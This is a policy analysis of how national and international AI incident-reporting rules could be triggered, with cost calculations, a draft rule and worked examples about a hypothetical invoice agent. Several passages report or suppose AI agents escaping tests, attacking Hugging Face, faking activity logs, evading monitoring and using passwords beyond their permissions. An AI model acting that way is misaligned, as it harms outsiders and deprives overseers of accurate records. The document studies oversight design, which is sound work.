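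The three discarded incidents were an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, the Israeli military's use of AI to choose targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting. In the ricin case, there was no evidence that the accused had used AI. If investigators had found that a model helped him make the poison, the third criterion would have required immediate escalation. The Moltbook alert would have become an escalation if criminals had used the tokens to move money. Both results depended on facts in private records, such as the accused's chat history or Moltbook's access logs.

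The framework says that it excludes no field, but the assessors discarded one of the ten incidents because it was military. They considered it potentially the most severe of the ten, and they suggest that such cases might be referred elsewhere or at least recorded.

The severity scale also worked badly for psychological harm. It relies on outcomes that are easy to count and has no way to combine different types of harm or to treat harm to a child as more serious. In their discussion, Gomez and colleagues say that neither the Grok images nor the chatbot harms reached level 4 in any category, and that both escalated because they spread across borders. But their summary of results gives the chatbot harms a combined score of 4. Officials in different countries will probably also score the same incident differently, since the framework's own designers did.

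Harms that never stop pose another difficulty. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of its weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Because people use the product worldwide, the sixth criterion would be met every week, and governments would learn nothing from a permanent state of escalation. Gomez and colleagues recommend measuring a normal level first and escalating when the harm rises well above it. But somebody would have to decide what level of psychosis or mania among users to accept as normal, and developers now decide this themselves.

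The time limits can also split a slow campaign into separate incidents. In the Russian case, the assessor would have treated a new incident separately unless it occurred within the set period after the previous one. Intelligence analysts and journalists later established the connections, but the framework has no procedure for reopening an expired period. According to Gomez and Machado, some campaigns of this kind left no sign in any developer's systems, so even full reporting by developers would have missed them.

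Gomez and colleagues mainly looked for incidents that reporting rules would miss. But their sixth criterion could also produce far too many escalations, because it sets no minimum for harm confirmed in two countries. If the invoice agent cost one supplier in Brazil and another in Chile $100 each, the criterion, read literally, would require an international response. Agents that serve customers worldwide could meet it every day.

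The framework's accuracy is also unknown. Gomez and colleagues chose and assessed the ten incidents themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results. In the tests of Annex 2, experts decided which events deserved an international response, but no independent panel did this for the ten incidents, so nobody can calculate the framework's sensitivity or specificity.

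### The channel between the United States and China

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. China's statement the following day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. Neither government appears to have published rules on which incidents must be reported through the channel or by when, so each can decide for itself which incidents to report, if any.

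A government may have selfish reasons to notify another country. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and began probing China's power grid, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack. The American government would then benefit from explaining quickly, even if doing so was somewhat embarrassing. It would have much less reason to report an agent that had copied a Chinese company's price list without being noticed, because China would be unlikely to retaliate.

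A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union set a more definite duty to notify for a similar danger. It required each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also had to give advance notice of planned missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

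### Notice of a planned deployment

The nuclear convention applies only to accidents. In April 2011, the operator of Japan's damaged Fukushima plant deliberately released about 10,000 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea to make room for more dangerous water. South Korea complained that Japan hadn't told it beforehand. The health regulations likewise apply to events, and the flowchart by Gomez and colleagues starts when somebody detects an incident. A government could follow any of these and still tell other countries nothing about a risky AI agent until it went wrong.

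However, countries can have a duty to notify each other of planned activities. The Commission's articles include this duty, as does the Espoo Convention of 1991, a binding treaty on environmental assessment whose parties are mostly European. Under the convention, for example, a country planning a large dam must notify any country where the dam is likely to cause significant environmental harm, no later than it informs its own public.

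Deciding whom to notify is harder for an AI model than for a dam, because a model released online could affect almost every country, not just those downstream. A notice to 190 governments would soon leak, so it couldn't safely describe the model's weaknesses, and without those details it would add little to the company's public announcement. If governments also adopted the Commission's six-month wait, the duty to notify would delay releases much as a licensing rule would.

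Advance notice would be more useful for a model that the public doesn't know about, or for an agent that will work inside particular countries' systems. Before the invoice agent connects to suppliers in Brazil, the American government could give Brazilian officials a contact at the company and tell them how to recognise the agent's activity. As with the missile launches, this notice would depend on where the agent is going, which the company knows, rather than how likely it is to do harm. It would not cover an agent that went somewhere nobody had planned, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, so countries would still need a duty to report accidents.

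Governments would probably exempt the systems that worry their rivals most. *On early notification* (2019) reproduces the nuclear convention's list of covered activities, which includes reactors, waste and even power sources for spacecraft, but not nuclear weapons. A government that told a rival about a new model's ability to break into protected networks would reveal a possible weapon and might prompt the rival to build or steal one. Advance notice is therefore more realistic for commercial agents whose owners want other countries to allow them.

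## Ways to write a trigger when effects are uncertain

A government can warn other countries only about dangers it knows of, so those warnings depend on its domestic reporting rules. Legislators can decide what a company must do while a deployment's effects are unknown and which mistakes will cost it money, even though they can't make those effects predictable.

### A precise list with a catch-all clause

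A list of specific events reduces both over-reporting and under-reporting, but only for events that its drafters foresaw. Nobody drafting a list in 2025 would have thought of agents taking over a dormant wiki to leave each other messages. A catch-all clause, such as "any other event likely to cause serious harm outside the company", can cover events like this. The International Health Regulations combine the two, listing some diseases that countries must always report and giving four questions for deciding whether to report anything else. The AI Incident Reporting Act would instead let the Department of Commerce add items to its list, which gives companies more certainty but only helps with an unforeseen type of event after it has first occurred.

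A catch-all clause makes part of the rule vague again, and under a heavy fine a cautious company will report every oddity. Lowering the fine alone can stop the company from reporting at all. Suppose a written report costs $50,000, the authority discovers 30 per cent of unreported events, and the maximum fine under the clause is $50,000. Not reporting then costs at most $15,000 on average, which is less than the cost of a report, so the company never reports. If a $2,000 phone call satisfies the clause, the company calls once it thinks there is about a 13 per cent chance that the event is reportable, and a needless call wastes little time.

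Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. If those items are all physical injuries, the phrase might not cover a hijacked website.

### A short first notice and a presumption

Companies often report late because they are still working out what happened. The EU's Code of Practice accepts an early, uncertain report that the company later updates, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would do the same. Suppose a company suspects ten reportable events in a year, needs 12 days to investigate each, and confirms four. If it must notify on suspicion, the authority hears about those four 12 days sooner but also receives six notices that the company later withdraws. The authority would spend three hours reading those six, at half an hour each.

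This approach fails if the first notice has too little detail for officials to tell whether it is urgent. The notice should at least include the systems affected, whether the agent is still active and how sure the company is. The approach also fails if a withdrawn notice can embarrass the company years later, because lawyers will then insist on finishing the investigation before the company sends one.

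A rebuttable presumption sets the default when effects remain uncertain. European law already uses one for models above 10^25 operations. A legislature could also use one for events, for example by presuming that any unauthorized change to an outsider's records is serious. The company would have to show that the change was harmless, which makes sense because it has the logs. Missing logs would then count against the company, whereas they can help it under California's discovery rule.

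However, the company would have to send its rebuttal to the authority, and a rebuttal that describes the event already serves as a notice. The presumption is therefore more useful for deciding what follows the first notice, such as regular updates or an outside investigation. It is also unfair when nobody could prove the event harmless. For example, if the invoice agent opened a payroll file, its developer may be able to show that the agent didn't send the file anywhere, but it couldn't rule out that an employee of the supplier copied the file that night.

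### Reasonable belief and a duty to investigate

The reasonable-belief tests in New York and Illinois reduce under-reporting, but a company can still avoid collecting the facts. A duty to investigate would close that gap. The law could require a company to review every alert from its monitoring system within five working days, and treat the company as knowing whatever a competent review would have found.

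Having people review the evidence costs far more than storing it. If each of a million monthly tasks produces 50 kilobytes of logs, the total is only 50 gigabytes. Checking 1 per cent of those tasks at two minutes each would take about 330 hours a month. A law that required companies to investigate everything would be unworkable, and one that required only "appropriate" monitoring would create another vague standard.

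GovAI's proposals on preserving data and tracing actions to particular agents are more concrete. If the invoice agent logged in with an identifier, a supplier that noticed a strange login could tell whom to call, and the developer would find it harder to claim it had no reason to investigate.

Agents may also interfere with the investigation. Matias and Zhang (2026) warn in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that no reliable method exists to prevent this. OpenAI's agents reportedly faked parts of their activity logs during the attack on Hugging Face. A duty to keep logs should therefore require a copy that the agent can't edit.

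### Near misses and events inside the company

GovAI also wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Some earlier proposals were narrower. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compares frontier AI with civil nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and calls for a legally mandated regime for incidents after deployment. The incidents of 2026 are a good argument against limiting reporting to that stage. For example, the attack on Hugging Face began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

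Including near misses, such as blocked attempts, reduces under-reporting where outsiders can see least. It also takes up the authority's time, because a busy agent may produce hundreds of blocked attempts a month. A company could report those as quarterly totals and send a separate report only if luck or the last working safeguard prevented an incident. An attempt to log in with an expired password would usually go into the totals. If such attempts rose from 300 to 900 a month after an update, officials could see the increase in the totals but not in a report on any single attempt.

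The totals stop being useful if officials rank companies by them, because the ranking would reward weak monitoring.

### Different channels and deadlines

The EU's Code and the American state laws set shorter deadlines for more urgent events, so authorities hear about emergencies quickly and companies don't have to rush every other report. But a company may not know on the first day how severe an incident is. A law could require the shorter deadline when severity is in doubt and let the company downgrade the incident later. Without that rule, uncertain cases get the longer deadline, even though early help might matter in those cases.

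A single channel may also work badly if it is meant both to teach safety lessons and to hold companies responsible. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare nine industries and find that few systems are designed to do both. A company won't volunteer an account of its mistakes to an agency it fears will fine it. Wei and Heim suggest that a government pursuing both goals may need separate systems.

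They also argue for taking reports from more people. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that the aviation regulator's systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added information to another 7 per cent that others had submitted. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be a form on which suppliers could report damage without knowing which model had caused it.

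More channels make it harder to connect related reports. One agency might receive the supplier's complaint and another the developer's report. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, address this with what Wei and Heim call a "federated" regime, in which government, industry and non-profits all use one reporting standard. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, has a similar concern. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* asks for timely delivery of information to people who can act on it.

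### Sorting the reports and checking for silence

A loose trigger does less damage if officials can triage the reports they receive. In the Carnegie Endowment's study of California's law, Ziosi and her co-authors say that how to triage reports and which companies to cover are among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. California will have to make both choices before it has much experience. One of the co-authors has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which will do the triage.

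The state's current form collects little information that would help officials sort reports. The state could also ask whether the agent is still active, whether it reached outside systems, whether its operator could stop it, and whether the company has seen the behaviour before. Officials should then record which reports they used, something American police mostly don't do with reports from banks. This work needs trained staff, which is why Kolt and colleagues list government resources among the conditions for useful reporting.

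The authority needs audits to find events that developers fail to report, because sorting only helps with reports that arrive. Suppose an auditor draws 60 events at random from a developer's internal records and finds that the developer reported every one it should have. If the developer had reported only 95 per cent of such events, the chance of that result would be less than 5 per cent. The test is cheap and doesn't require a higher fine, because it raises the chance of detection. If audits raise that chance from 30 to 70 per cent, a company that would lose $600,000 by reporting and faces a $1 million penalty for not reporting has a reason to report, provided it is at least 86 per cent sure that the event is reportable.

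An audit of records misses whatever the company never recorded. The auditor could partly address this by planting 20 harmless violations in the agent's activity and counting how many the monitoring system catches.

Illinois requires outside audits, and the FRONTIER Act would too. GovAI proposes independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough. EU law doesn't require these investigations. Senator Ed Markey has proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight within companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). But an investigation begins only once somebody knows of an incident, so it can reveal more about known cases but does little to uncover unreported ones.

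### Updating thresholds and looking beyond frontier models

Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to state what a threshold is meant to achieve and to plan for changing its value and, if necessary, what it measures. California's yearly review falls short of this advice because it leaves out the catastrophic-risk limits, and the FRONTIER Act falls short because it allows only upward adjustments.

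Frequent changes to a threshold make it harder for companies to plan, and each review gives lobbyists another chance to influence it. Raising a threshold also removes the evidence needed to judge whether that was a mistake, as American merger authorities discovered after 2001. An authority could preserve some of that evidence by requiring a random 10% of newly exempt companies to keep reporting for two years.

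A trigger could measure something other than compute. In a memo on New York's law, Matias and Zhang argue that compute thresholds can't account for AI agents, and that autonomy, deployment context and tool use would be better criteria. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and half of the agents that people downloaded could operate in unconstrained environments. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads, and no frontier developer would have had anything to report about such a worm.

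Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including companies that build on open-weight models. This would reduce under-reporting of ordinary harm, which current laws barely cover. It could also require many small firms to report. If 50,000 firms each filed one report a year, the authority would receive about 200 every working day, almost three times as many as the FDA's cancer office received about drug trials. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, which helps the firms but not the officials who read the reports.

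"Autonomy" is also harder to measure than compute. A law could replace the term with questions that any operator can answer, such as whether a person approves each action, whose records the agent can change and how many actions it takes in a month. The answers describe the agent's access, which a company knows before anyone knows how the agent will use it.

### Protecting companies that report

None of these choices helps much if a company fares worse by reporting honestly than by staying silent. Legislators can reduce this disadvantage with a safe harbour, a rule that protects those who meet its conditions. The weakest kind only stops others from using the report itself as evidence. A stronger kind reduces the penalty for the underlying conduct, and the strongest removes liability altogether.

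GovAI proposed in September 2026 that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Under the same brief, developers would have to plan how to fix their failures, and someone would check that they did. Kolt and colleagues also favour protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

Kolt and colleagues also suggest something like a bond for a voluntary scheme. Developers would pay before joining and get the money back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. Unlike a fine, a bond works on a company that might be bankrupt by the time anyone catches it. But the incentive shrinks as the developer gets its money back. Suppose a developer pays $10 million, receives $2 million back each year and would lose the rest if caught hiding an incident. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, hiding one would cost it $3 million on average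 in the first year and $600,000 in the fifth. If reporting would also cost it $600,000, it would no longer gain anything by being honest in the fifth year.

A statute can protect companies that report from liability and antitrust problems, but not from reputational risk. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, expects companies to withhold information from Gold Eagle, a programme in which they share newly found software vulnerabilities with three federal departments, if disclosure creates any of these problems.

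### Whom the White House's relief would cover

On 12 November 2026, officials of the Super Intelligence Force urged federal agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents. Accounts of the meeting differ on who would benefit. Bloomberg, as relayed by Shorouk News and following an earlier Semafor report, said the aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. An unnamed official said that agencies' standards for acting on such incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. The limits would last 12 months, with a possible extension.

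Other reports discuss the victims of attacks. Geller writes in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, a report for the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, that the task force wants regulators to refrain from enforcement action against companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. CNA describes two separate discussions, one about standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and the other about ways for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*, a Turkish article based on Reuters, makes the same distinction.

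The relief most likely covers organizations that suffer an attack, including an AI developer that is hacked. Nothing in these accounts clearly extends it to a developer whose own agent attacks someone else. If the invoice agent broke into a supplier's payment system, a regulator might excuse the supplier's weak password. The agent's developer would have no comparable assurance, even though the government needs its report more.

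The recommendation also doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs. It asks only federal agencies for restraint, so it wouldn't have prevented California's lawsuit against OpenAI. A developer might also worry about where its report will go. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the task force designing an early-warning system also plans a committee on law enforcement and consumer protection, which would include the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC's chairman already sits on the task force. A 2015 law that protects companies when they monitor networks and share information about digital threats was also due to expire in December.

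### Whether protection shields negligence

Critics fear that relief of this kind rewards carelessness. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, by the privacy group EPIC, objects to several senators' proposal to limit major technology firms' liability and the states' power to act against them. The worry applies to any relief that covers the conduct as well as the report, though EPIC was not writing about the task force.

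Suppose better safeguards for the invoice agent would cost $200,000 a year and prevent one incident a year in which suppliers lose $1 million. Without a reporting law, suppliers discover the cause and recover their losses 40 per cent of the time. The developer therefore expects to pay them $400,000 a year, so it buys the safeguards. If filing a report costs $50,000 and gives the developer complete immunity, it saves $150,000 a year by skipping the safeguards and reporting the incident. The authority then learns about the incident, but the suppliers bear the full $1 million loss.

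Protecting only the report avoids this, because suppliers who find other evidence can still sue. But the law should probably also require the developer to tell the suppliers, and then all of them can sue. Reporting then costs the developer $1.05 million. Staying silent has an expected cost of $700,000, made up of $400,000 in damages and $300,000 from a 30 per cent chance of a $1 million fine, so the developer stays silent.

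A partial reduction could do better. If a company that reports on time and tells its victims pays only 60 per cent of their losses, reporting costs it $650,000, compared with $700,000 for staying silent. The safeguards, at $200,000, are still cheaper than either. Suppliers as a group also do better, since they are certain to recover 60 per cent of their losses instead of having a 40 per cent chance of recovering them all. The right reduction would change with the figures, and a supplier that could easily have proved its case would recover less than it would have without the reduction.

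The terms of such a bargain are hard to set in the United States because it is unclear what developers are liable for now, so a government that grants immunity doesn't know how much liability it is waiving. Lawmakers and lawyers are debating whether the main federal hacking statute, the FTC's powers or a new law should apply when an AI agent hacks someone on its own. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) finds that existing law may offer no clear-cut answer.

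This is a good reason to start with a pilot. Twelve months could be long enough, but only if somebody records the number of reports, their delays and the share that officials found useful, both before and during the relief. Authorities have not published such figures for AI incidents, so the first year of any safe harbour may have no baseline.

### An illustrative trigger

The rule below combines these choices. It is an illustration, and its numbers are starting points that an authority would have to test.

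1. **Who must report.** The rule covers any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covers any company that supplies an agent able to change records or send commands on other organizations' systems, if its customers' agents together take more than 100,000 such actions a month. A company that builds an agent on a downloaded model counts as the supplier.
2. **Before release.** Ten working days before it first releases a model or agent, or gives one a new kind of access to outsiders' systems, the company sends a two-page notice. The notice states what the system can reach, how many actions the company expects, how to stop it and the highest rate of damage that testing has not ruled out.
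3. **After an event.** The company reports within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief in any of the following, whether in training, testing, internal use or public use. The deadline is 24 hours if the danger continues.
   - Its system acted on an outsider's system without permission.
   - Someone copied its model's weights without permission.
   - Its system evaded monitoring or a command to stop.
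   - Its system contributed to a death, a serious injury or losses above $1 million from a common cause.
4. **Anything else.** The company telephones the authority about any other event that a careful developer would expect to lead to serious harm outside the company. An honest misjudgement under this clause carries no fine.
5. **Near misses.** The company sends totals every three months, and a separate report if only luck or the last safeguard prevented an event in clause 3.
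6. **Investigation.** The company keeps logs that its system can't alter for a year and reviews every alert within five working days. An unauthorized action on an outsider's system counts as serious until the company shows otherwise.
7. **Protection.** Nobody may use a report as evidence against the company that sent it. A company that reports on time and tells the victims pays reduced damages, unless it already knew of the weakness and left it open.
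8. **Checks.** Auditors compare logs with reports every year. The authority publishes the share of reports it used and may move any number in the rule up or down.

### Three deployments under the rule

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to publish its weights. It must send a notice ten working days before publication, which gives officials some time to ask for more tests. Two of its answers in the notice will be short, because the company can't stop copies that other people have downloaded and doesn't know how many actions those copies will take. If another firm turns the model into an agent that makes 500,000 changes a month to suppliers' records, that firm becomes the agent's supplier and must report the agent's incidents.

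A criminal who downloads the model will report nothing, and the original developer will seldom learn what happened. Even if the developer learns that somebody stripped out the model's safeguards and used it in an attack that injured people, the rule does not make clear whether the attack involved the developer's system or the attacker's. And if the model took only 5 × 10^25 operations to train, its developer does not have to give notice.

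The second deployment is the invoice agent. Its developer must give notice before release because the agent can change suppliers' records. The developer must disclose that 3,000 clean trials are consistent with damage in as many as 1 task in 1,000, but doesn't have to predict the harm. Suppose a monitor flags on Monday that the agent used a clerk's password to enter a supplier's system, and an engineer confirms it on Wednesday. The report is due on Saturday, even if the agent changed nothing.

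It is harder to decide whether to report errors the agent makes within its permissions. If the agent may edit bank details and enters the wrong ones, it has acted with permission, so the developer reports only when losses from a common cause exceed $1 million. At $2,500 per supplier, the errors would have to affect more than 400 suppliers. If one faulty update caused all the errors, the developer can count them easily. If the agent tends to misread several unrelated invoice formats, engineers could reasonably disagree about whether there is one cause or several. Permission can also be unclear, for example when a manager has told the agent to settle the invoices "whatever it takes".

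Suppose the developer retrains the agent slightly so that it handles dates better. The agent gains no new access, so the developer doesn't have to file a notice, which is the right result for nearly all such minor upgrades. To prevent a company from splitting a large change into many small ones, the authority should compare the agent's access with the access described in the last notice, not with what the agent had the day before.

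But suppose this upgrade also raises the agent's error rate from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 3 in 10,000. The developer probably won't notice. In 3,000 trial runs, the old version has a 74 per cent chance of making no errors and the new one a 41 per cent chance, so seeing no errors is weak evidence that the rate hasn't risen. With 100,000 runs, the developer would expect about 10 errors from the old version and 30 from the new one, but few companies would test a date fix that thoroughly.

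At a million tasks a month, the upgrade causes 200 additional errors, which cost suppliers $2,500 each, or $500,000 a month. If only the additional errors share a cause, the losses reach $1 million after two months. If the 100 errors a month that the agent was already making have the same cause, the losses reach $1 million after about 40 days. The rule doesn't specify which count is right, and the developer may not be able to tell the old errors from the new.
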